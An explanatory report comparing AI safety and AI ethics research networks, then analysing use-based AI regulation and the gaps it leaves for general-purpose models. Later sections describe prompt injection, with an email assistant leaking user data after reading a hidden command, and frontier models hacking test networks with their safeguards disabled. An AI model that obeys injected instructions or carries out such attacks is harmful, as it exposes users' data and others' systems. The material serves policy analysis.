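When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled, the top 5% of authors still carry 86.4% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people writing a great many papers with a great many co-authors. Roytburg and Miller wrote that removing the top authors broke links much faster in the real network than in the comparison networks. But in their own table, removing the top 5% reduced the links by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the shuffled one and 59 in the rewired one. The version published in July 2026 no longer mentions the removal test in the abstract but keeps the claim in the text.

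In the removal test, taking out the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so they do have more than their share of cross-field ties. A similar pattern seems to hold within AI safety. Doctoral students in the social sciences mapped co-authorship among 200 prominent, hand-picked safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the authors belonged to a single connected network. People with more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of the authors but over 60% of the top quarter of connectors. The sample is small and the work is preliminary, but it suggests that relying on a few well-connected people is normal within a field as well as between fields.

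Researchers in the two fields are also closer to each other than the word "schism" implies. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so the average ethics researcher was slightly closer to the safety field than to other ethics researchers. At seven links, the difference between cross-field and same-field pairs was no longer statistically significant.

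### Do papers discuss the other field?

Researchers can read and argue with each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for this kind of engagement in 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The safety papers in their sample include work from 35 companies, institutes and other organisations, so the sample covers some of the research a search of conferences would miss.

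A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. *Engagement* is how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the fields. *Integration* is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting scores below 3 as low gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
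| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Of the papers, 95.4% were disengaged, and only 163 fell into the other three modes. The test was strict because the model was instructed not to count overlap in subject matter as engagement. An ethics paper about training a chatbot on human feedback, a standard safety topic, would get the lowest engagement score unless it also discussed safety research as a field. Many technical papers have no reason to discuss the other field. For example, a paper on a better way to train an image classifier on badly labelled photographs would not normally comment on AI ethics.

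About 40% of safety papers referred to ethics research, while 25% of ethics papers referred to safety research. Most of these references were made in passing. Among papers that mentioned the other field, 5.5% of the ethics papers confronted it, compared with 0.9% of the safety papers. The confrontational ethics papers argued, for example, that worries about loss of control assume AI systems work better than they do. Critical bridging appeared in around 5% of the papers in each group.

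Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 disengaged papers chosen at random. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures are not independent evidence because they had seen the model's reasoning.

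The best-supported claim of separation is that researchers in each field rarely discuss the other field's arguments. This finding could still hold if the model had made a fair number of mistakes. If it had overlooked real engagement in 3% of the disengaged papers, about 100 papers would move and the disengaged share would fall to about 92.5%. Comparisons among the rare modes of engagement are less reliable because there were only 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers.

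### Which problems do they share?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they studied and the remedies they proposed. Several problems turned up in both fields, though researchers usually approached them with different worries:

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers ask | What safety researchers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Can the people affected understand a decision and act on it? | What is happening inside the model, and can we monitor or control it? |
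| Poor benchmarks | Are the outcomes fair? | Is the system robust, and could it do something dangerous? |
| Undocumented training data | Who is accountable for copied or abusive material? | What has the model memorized, and how well does it generalize? |
| Data that changes over time | Does a fair system stay fair? | Does a reliable system stay reliable? |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm? | Is the system technically reliable throughout its life? |

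Both fields also study malicious use, including ways to get around a model's safeguards, and both try to teach AI systems human values.

Other problems belong almost entirely to one side. Only ethics papers dealt much with racial disparities, facial recognition or how people can challenge automated decisions, and they gave far more attention to working conditions and environmental impact. Only safety papers used the vocabulary of catastrophic risk, and almost no others studied AIs that improve themselves or collude with each other, or models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Among methods, involving affected people in design was almost absent from safety research, and most techniques for tracing the internal workings of language models were absent from ethics research.

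The papers that engaged with the other field were mostly about values and governance. About 31% of the critical bridging papers worked on moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers worked on making models robust to attacks or unusual inputs, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. As a result, some practical questions don't clearly belong to either field. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote an earlier finding that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalized groups. Studying this problem properly requires attention to both the safeguard and the people it affects.

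The two fields have become more alike in their language, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers more than the reverse. Their interests may really be converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that the change could also come from researchers using the same AI tools to write.

### What counts as safety research?

All these results depend on which papers are included. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed safety papers published up to November 2023 and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, meaning bad or unusual data that makes a system fail. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers on existential risk. A later summary, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete ways to reduce a risk.

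This is evidence against the idea that safety researchers write mainly about extinction, but the search method partly determined the result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for AI papers containing words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistical work by people who may never have considered themselves AI safety researchers. They also left out, as they acknowledge, most preprints and all of the online forums where people discuss existential risk at length.

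The gap can disappear when AI safety is defined more broadly. *The state of global AI safety research*, an analysis by the research-data project ETO, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. Its notable clusters of safety research included algorithmic fairness and gender bias, so under its definition much of AI ethics is part of AI safety.

### Is so little contact unusual?

Scientists in general tend to work with people like themselves. *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT* found that co-authors there tended to favour colleagues from their own department. At University College Dublin, collaborations nearly doubled between 1998 and 2007, and Obermeier and Brauckmann (2010), in *Interdisciplinary patterns of a university*, attribute almost all the growth to collaboration within a single school. Even specialisms within a discipline can be inward-looking.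 *We are Who We Cite* (2023) singles out machine translation as a part of language processing whose researchers cite each other a great deal.

Research on AI in education, which is interdisciplinary by design, is a closer comparison. In *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Co-Authorship Networks at Multiple Scales*, Feng and Kirkley (2020) found that the variety of disciplines came mostly from individuals who had each published in several, rather than from co-authors with different backgrounds. The many mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data could be similar, if their scores reflect real work in both fields.

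The two studies can't be compared directly because Feng and Kirkley used broad disciplines and each author's whole publication record, while Roytburg and Miller scored authors on a narrow set of papers that included the ones those authors had written together.

Some evidence suggests that wider contact is possible. Xie, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Feature analysis of multidisciplinary scientific collaboration patterns based on PNAS*, examined 52,803 papers from one multidisciplinary journal and found that a considerable fraction of authors did interdisciplinary research, including people with few papers or collaborators. However, such a journal may attract people who work across disciplines.

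Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh applied their method to another pair of neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and speech recognition. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little contact, but not that they have less contact than researchers in other neighbouring fields.

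## How does use-based regulation work, and why was it chosen?

Use-based regulation of AI comes largely from product safety law, in which a maker's duties depend on the product's intended use. The European Union adapted that model to AI, while Colorado and California have written narrower rules for automated decisions about people.

### The product-safety model

European safety rules for products such as machines, toys and medical devices follow roughly the same steps:

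1. The maker states what the product is for.
2. The maker works out what could go wrong in that use, and in any misuse that people are likely to attempt.
3. The maker reduces those risks and checks the product against the legal requirements. This check is a *conformity assessment*, and for some riskier products an outside body has to carry it out.
4. The maker puts a CE mark on the product to show that it meets the rules, and sells it.
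5. Public inspectors, known as *market surveillance authorities*, watch the products on sale. They can demand documents, order changes or have a product recalled.

The stated purpose determines which risks count. A heart-rate sensor sold to joggers is a gadget, but the same sensor sold for diagnosing heart disease is a medical device, and the company has to show that doctors can rely on the readings. The company also uses the purpose to decide whom to test the sensor on and which errors to look for.

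### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set out its approach to AI in a February 2020 White Paper. As Boine and Rolnick (2023) recount in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, the Commission wanted to classify applications as high-risk based on "whether both the sector and the intended use involve significant risks". Health care is a risky sector, but software that books hospital appointments would not normally have been high-risk, because a fault in it would rarely hurt anyone. The Commission made an exception for recruitment, which it wanted to treat as high-risk in every sector.

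In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission replaced this two-part test with lists of particular uses. The final Act keeps that structure, with different duties for different levels of risk:

| Level | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Do not sell or use | February 2025 for eight practices, December 2026 for a ninth |
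| High-risk use (Annex III) | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, credit scoring | Risk management, testing, documentation, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk product (Annex I) | AI safety component in a surgical robot | Much the same, combined with existing product rules | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | August 2026, with an extension to December 2026 for marking the output of older generators |
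| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost none | – |

Most of the prohibitions in the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, are about particular practices. The ninth, which covers AI-made child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images of real people, departs a little from the product-safety model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, bans providers from selling a system intended for making such material. The ban also covers a system without reasonable safeguards whose capabilities make that result foreseeable and reproducible.

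*Annex III*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list includes credit scoring, for instance, but not detecting financial fraud. The Commission has to review the list every year and can change it without a new law.

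While preparing the proposal, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its answers to common questions. However, the Act as adopted required all providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that the 2026 amendments softened.

### A hiring tool, from classification to incident report

Once the high-risk duties apply, the software firm from the earlier example must classify its applicant-ranking tool before selling it in the EU. Annex III covers systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, and in its worked examples in *Employment*, the European Commission treats ranking tools as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. The Commission reasons that the scores are still a main input to the decision and could push women or disabled candidates down the list. In *Employment Spotlight*,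 the law firm McCann FitzGerald similarly warns employers that adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself change a tool's classification.

Some recruitment software is exempt from the high-risk duties. A program that only schedules interviews or checks a professional licence against an official register performs a "narrow procedural task", which the Act exempts. A provider that relies on this exemption still has to record its reasoning and register the system. A program that helps candidates improve their own CVs is outside the category altogether, because the employer doesn't control it.

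The ranking tool gets no such exemption, so the firm has to set up a risk management process. Under the European Commission's published text of *Article 9*, the process has four parts:

- identifying known and foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the tool as intended
- estimating how serious those risks are, including under foreseeable misuse
- looking for further risks in data collected after the tool goes on sale
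- adopting measures against the risks it has found

The firm has to repeat this throughout the tool's life. It also has to test the tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds it chose in advance. For example, it could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair took time off to raise children. If the tool shortlists 300 applicants without a career break and 240 with one, the gap is six percentage points. A firm that had set a limit of two points would have to change the tool.

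The article requires only that the thresholds suit the intended purpose and that any remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". It does not specify how large a gap is acceptable, which leaves the firm a lot of discretion. Official technical standards should eventually narrow that discretion. A firm that follows them is presumed to have complied with the law, as Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* (2025).

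The firm also has duties concerning its training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions and human oversight. It may process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias if no other data would do and it follows strict safeguards. Because the firm built the tool on another company's language model, the two companies also need a written agreement on the information and technical access the firm needs to comply.

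The firm then assesses its own compliance. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the Digital Omnibus. Self-assessment is cheaper and faster, but no independent assessor has to examine the ranking tool before employers use it. After the assessment, the firm registers the tool in an EU database.

The employer has its own duties under *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission. It must follow the instructions, keep the logs for at least six months and appoint a competent person with the authority to oversee the tool. It must also tell applicants that the tool is helping to make decisions about them. But an ordinary private employer doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Smuha describes that duty as applying to public authorities and to companies that use AI for credit scoring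 or insurance pricing.

Suppose the employer reads a sample of rejected applications and finds that the tool has been marking down women with career breaks. The Act's definition of a *serious incident* includes a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination counts. The employer must tell the firm immediately, and then the authorities. If the employer has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, it must also stop using the tool.

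The firm must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the tool probably caused the breach, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. *Article 73*, as published by the European Commission, shortens the limit to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". That last category covers some breaches that affect people in several EU countries, so it could easily include discrimination by a popular hiring tool.

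After reporting, the firm must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the tool in a way that could hide the cause. The market surveillance authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights.

This process is probably weakest at the start, because discrimination can be hard to notice. An applicant sees only her own rejection, and an employer who never samples the rejected applications may have nothing to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) also warns that authorities will struggle to apply the threshold for a serious incident consistently.

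### The delay of the high-risk duties

The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance harder and more expensive. The Commission had wanted to link the start to the readiness of standards, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates.

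The delay's effects can last beyond the new dates, because the high-risk duties generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties take effect. If the software firm starts selling its ranking tool in November 2027, it can keep selling new copies without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, but private employers could use an old tool for much longer. Many firms will probably want to update their products sooner, though.

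The Omnibus did not delay the part of the Act that contains Article 73, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. The reporting duty has little to apply to for now, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and most systems sold before then are exempt unless their design changes.

### Automated decisions in Colorado and California

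Colorado adopted a broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The state first postponed the law from February to June 2026. Then, after a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was on the way (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the replacement, told CBS News (2026) that the earlier law "was pretty aggressive".

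Colorado's governor signed the new statute, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The statute covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences "consequential decisions". These are decisions about employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care, education and essential government services, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

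Colorado's law covers areas similar to those in the EU's list, but the duties are quite different. Colorado dropped its requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The new law instead provides for notices to consumers, explanations after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct data and meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

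These rights would help an applicant whom a tool rejected because it misread the dates on her CV. They would do less about the career-break problem. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 76% of applicants who had taken a break and 70% of those who hadn't. Nobody could detect that difference from a single explanation. Someone has to compare many decisions, and the 2024 law would have given companies more reason to do so. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but a rejected applicant may not know that she has a case.

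California has two sets of rules that affect hiring tools. Since October 2025, the state's Civil Rights Council has explicitly applied employment discrimination law to automated decision systems, and employers must keep the related records for four years. The state's privacy agency has written rules for automated technology used in significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. From January 2027, companies covered by these rules must give notice before using the technology for such a decision, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

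California's privacy rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter understands the tool's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result, the decision doesn't count as automated. The same ranking tool could therefore be high-risk in the EU but not covered by California's privacy rules. California's approach gives companies a reason to involve people properly, but it depends on recruiters examining the applications and not just approving the ranking.

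### A narrower case: acne prescriptions

A use-based rule can also cover a much narrower task. Utah's AI policy office can make regulatory agreements with companies for supervised tests of their products. A hypothetical agreement might let an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

Suppose the agreement also reduces human supervision in stages. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician would review the AI's decisions after it made them. From then on, a physician would check only a weekly sample.

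This imagined arrangement works well in theory because the state can specify exactly what it is allowing. The task is choosing an acne treatment, the patients are people with acne, and an error is a prescription that a doctor would not have written. The first stage also prevents harm while it produces evidence, since a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it.

How much the state can learn depends on how many patients physicians review. If they find no serious errors among 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none among 500, it is probably below 0.6%. (These are upper 95% confidence limits, found by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the error rate *p*, where *n* is the number of patients.) Both limits assume that reviewers catch every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones. A review of either size would most likely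 miss an error that harms one patient in 10,000, a risk that is easier to accept for a skin cream than for a heart drug.

### Why lawmakers and ethics researchers favoured this approach

Use-based rules were attractive partly because they respond to documented harms. Boine and Rolnick connect the design of the AI Act with two scandals. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants would reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Two years later, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used people's Facebook activity to infer their personalities and target political messages at them. Annex III of the Act includes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending and systems intended to influence how people vote.

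Ethics researchers had supplied much of the evidence for use-based rules. An audit like *Gender Shades* looks at a particular task, compares error rates between groups and names the companies responsible. A use-based law can require companies to run similar tests themselves. It can also put duties on the employer or bank that uses a system. That fits the view of Gebru and colleagues that harm comes from what people and companies do with automated systems.

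Lawmakers could also build on existing institutions. Under the AI Act, banks can meet some of their monitoring duties through the financial rules they already follow, and makers of medical devices can combine AI checks with their existing safety procedures. The Omnibus goes further for machinery by obliging the Commission to write AI requirements into the machinery rules. But countries were slow to set up the authorities the Act requires, so building on existing institutions was harder than it may have looked in 2021.

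Finally, the approach places little or no burden on most AI. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann explains the Act's four levels through the principles of precaution, which favours acting before harm occurs, and proportionality, which keeps the burden in line with the risk. A company that makes a spam filter shouldn't need the same paperwork as one that decides who gets a loan. Some people argue for the same reason that lawmakers should regulate only uses.

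These are good reasons to expect use-based rules to work for hiring or lending, but there is little evidence yet that the newest ones do. By December 2026, neither the EU's high-risk duties nor Colorado's new statute had started to apply.

Boine and Rolnick also give a less flattering explanation for the Act's design, which is that the Commission stuck to a plan it had made for an earlier kind of AI, such as COMPAS, a statistical formula with a single purpose. GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, came out in June 2020, four months after the White Paper and ten months before the proposal, but the Commission still based its proposal on intended purposes.

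## Which risks of general-purpose systems can use-based rules miss?

Use-based rules suit a product with one purpose and one company responsible for it, but a general-purpose model may have neither. There are five arguments that such rules will miss some of its risks. Some are much stronger than others, and they rest on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the rest.

### A system with no single purpose

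The applicant-ranking tool in the earlier example is easy to classify because its provider says what it is for. Suppose a manager instead pastes 200 CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The applicants face the same risk of bias, but the chatbot's provider describes it as an assistant for writing, research and everyday work, none of which is on the EU's list of high-risk uses. The provider also has a reason to keep that description vague, or to forbid use in recruitment in its terms of service.

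The AI Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse applies too late to address the manager's request, even though anyone could have predicted it. A provider has to consider such misuse when managing the risks of a system already classified as high-risk, and that classification depends on the system's intended purpose. Foreseeable misuse is by definition outside that purpose, so it can't by itself make a system high-risk.

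The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would address this by reading "intended purpose" broadly. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases". This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough to exclude a use if the provider's advertising or examples promote it. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, notes that the passage contradicts what some people had assumed about general-purpose assistants.

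On this reading, the chatbot is high-risk. The exemption for narrow procedural tasks probably wouldn't apply, because it excludes systems that profile people. The law firm Osborne Clarke says in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that recruitment systems usually profile people in some way.

The draft deals well with vague marketing but creates two new difficulties. First, Annex III lists about 25 uses, from scoring exams to assessing asylum applications. The maker of the ranking tool has to set test thresholds for only one of these uses, while the maker of the chatbot might need them for the whole list, even though most of its customers only want help with a letter. Second, once the chatbot is classed as high-risk, its provider must also evaluate foreseeable misuse, which arguably includes help with hacking. A rule written for hiring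 and lending would then be close to a rule for general-purpose systems themselves.

Many providers will probably prefer to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all their materials, which the draft allows. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system and so makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. The employer of the manager with the 200 CVs would then have to test and document a system that it knows only through a chat window, and it may well be unaware of this duty.

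The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but the law firm Slaughter and May wrote that there was no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. The text was apparently still a draft in early December.

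### Abilities that nobody planned

A provider can describe only the purposes it has thought of. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases its argument for regulating the most capable models largely on this point. Its 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that a model can acquire a dangerous ability without its developer planning or noticing it, and that the ability is then available to users nobody could have predicted. A law that supervises hospitals, police forces and power companies covers users a regulator can identify in advance, but it may do nothing about the others.

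Such surprises are possible because developers don't choose a language model's skills one by one. They train it to predict text, and later to solve problems, then test it to find out what it has learned. They can't test every possible task because there are too many. The model's abilities can also grow after release, when customers train it further on their own data, connect it to other software or find better ways to word their requests. For example, users discovered that some models solved more problems when told to reason step by step.

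In 2023 there was little evidence that models could unexpectedly develop dangerous abilities. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to models that had improved suddenly at modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. These abilities were not dangerous, and researchers disputed whether the jumps were real. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that the models then in use did not appear to have abilities that posed severe risks to public safety, so their warning was a forecast.

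By 2026 there was much better evidence, at least for hacking. In April Anthropic announced *Project Glasswing* (2026), under which it gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations instead of the public, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before similar models became widely available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, these organisations included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 others. The same article reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and that its skill at them came from general training in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

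An attacker who finds a weakness still needs an *exploit*, a way of using the weakness to do something forbidden. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to turn weaknesses into exploits and combine those into a complete attack.

A company that sells a model benefits from making it sound powerful, so outside checks matter. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and agreed that the model was a major advance in developing exploits. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

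In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder tests. The hardest of the new networks, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

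Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The true success rate under these conditions is therefore probably above 78% (the lower 95% confidence limit). But the conditions made the attacks easier. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards, which an ordinary customer would first have to get past. No security team was defending the network, and a company with alert defenders would be harder to attack. An error in the setup also gave the model a head start.

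For use-based rules, the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters more than the exact success rate. All three models are general-purpose, and a provider could use the same description of intended purpose for each. A classification based on that description would treat all three the same, even though two of them always broke in and the other never did.

The evidence for abilities that nobody *knew of* is weaker. Anthropic discovered what Mythos Preview could do before a general release, and hacking ability is not a very surprising by-product of programming skill. The 2026 results establish that a dangerous ability can develop without anyone aiming for it, and that careful testing can sometimes reveal it in time. No use-based rule made Anthropic test for this ability or hold the model back.

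A model's abilities in biology may not translate into actual harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of tasks in a real laboratory, either with AI models or with the internet alone. The models did very well on written biology tests, but only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, and the difference was not significant.

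The trial can't rule out a useful amount of help, though. With about 76 people in each group and so few finishing, it reached an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI roughly tripled the completion rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The participants were novices using models from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence of how much a late-2026 model would help a trained biologist. Hacking also differs from biology in that a model can carry out the whole attack itself, without anyone needing manual skill.

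People who favour regulating uses can also reply that an ability harms nobody until someone uses it, and that defenders need the same ability, as they do in Project Glasswing. A law that kept such models from everyone would have left the weaknesses in place for the next attacker. This is a strong objection to banning capable models, but a weaker one to requiring developers to find out what their models can do.

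### Users who do not comply

The AI Act's duties for deployers do little to restrain criminals, who will ignore them or, as purely personal users, may not be subject to them at all. The Act's lists of uses don't help much either. For example, AI is high-risk when it serves as a safety component in managing the electricity supply, but that category doesn't cover a model that a criminal uses to attack the supply.

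Real Instituto Elcano's *Risk without borders*, an analysis by a Spanish think tank, compares the Act with nine kinds of malicious use:

| Coverage in the AI Act | Malicious uses |
|---|---|
| No direct coverage | Biological and chemical weapons; AI agents released to cause destruction; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
| Partial or indirect | Disinformation and personalized persuasion; fake and abusive content; fraud; cyberattacks |
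| Extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

The Act covers only one kind of risk well, where the offender is a public body that can be located. For biological and chemical weapons, it imposes only general duties of risk management and incident reporting, which come from its separate rules for the most capable models. For cyberattacks, it does more to protect high-risk systems from attack than to stop people from using AI to attack.

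This is a harsh test, and not all of the gaps result from use-based regulation. The Act leaves out military AI because defence is the responsibility of the member states, and competition law normally deals with the concentration of corporate power. But Real Instituto Elcano also wanted to know whether the Act could serve as a model for other countries, which may lack the EU's other laws. The EU has since narrowed one gap by banning systems for making child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, which the analysis had criticized the Act for omitting.

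Lawmakers left many of the other gaps on purpose. Fraud, hacking and making biological weapons were crimes long before AI, and it would be odd to treat a fraudster more harshly for using a chatbot than for using a telephone. Supervising everyone's personal use of AI would also require mass surveillance. Real Instituto Elcano accepts both points but argues that AI makes crime easier and more rewarding, so the threat of prosecution deters fewer people.

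How much that answer matters depends on the crime. After an ordinary fraud, the police can look for the offender and the bank can sometimes return the money. Criminal law is a set of rules about uses, and for harms of that size it works about as well with AI as without it. It works much worse when the attacker is in another country or when the damage is too large to repair, as in an epidemic, where imprisoning the culprit would not compensate the victims.

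If a model runs on its developer's computers, the law can place duties on the developer. The new prohibition on abusive images does this by expecting providers to have reasonable safeguards. A similar rule for cyberattacks would be harder to write. Nobody needs abusive images for legitimate work, but security engineers and criminals may send a model the same requests. When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, it wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either.

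Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June 2026, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for models that block fewer requests. The company bases this access on who the users are because it can't reliably tell from a request what they intend.

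Even this control disappears if the developer publishes the model's parameters, because a user can then run the model on a private machine, where no supplier sees the requests. Parameters can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2023, Meta gave access to the parameters of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within a week people had posted them on several websites, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. A few weeks later, a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, though the result didn't match the original.

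Publishing models openly lets outsiders study them and makes them cheaper to use. Anderljung and colleagues agree that open publication can be an important public good, and would restrict it only for models whose abilities might be dangerous. They also mention that other developers commonly reproduce new results within one or two years. A law that prevents one company from publishing its model may therefore only delay the spread of its abilities. The delay is still worth having if hospitals and power companies use it to repair their software.

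### Inherited flaws and shared mistakes

Most companies that sell AI products did not train the model inside them. Suppose the software firm finds that its ranking tool marks down applicants with career breaks, and that the language model underneath is the cause. The firm can reword its instructions to the model, remove dates from the CVs or train the model a little further, if the supplier allows that. But it can't inspect the original training data or correct the fault for everyone else who uses the model. If the supplier replaces the model a month later, the firm's test results no longer describe its current product.

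Some flaws are hard to repair at any level. Anderljung and colleagues describe *prompt injection*, in which a model mistakes part of a text for an instruction. In their example, an email assistant reads a message containing a hidden command and sends the user's data to a stranger. A job applicant could try the same trick with invisible words in a CV. Every product built on a vulnerable model may inherit the weakness, whatever its intended purpose.

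But a firm can find out that its own product discriminates without understanding the model. It can submit matched applications and compare the results, as *Gender Shades* measured error rates without access to the companies' code. If the firm can't bring the gap in results below its limit, it can refuse to sell the tool or switch suppliers. The AI Act also requires a written agreement about the information and technical access the firm needs. A small firm may have little power to negotiate with a very large supplier, but that is a reason to give suppliers stronger duties, which a law about hiring can do.

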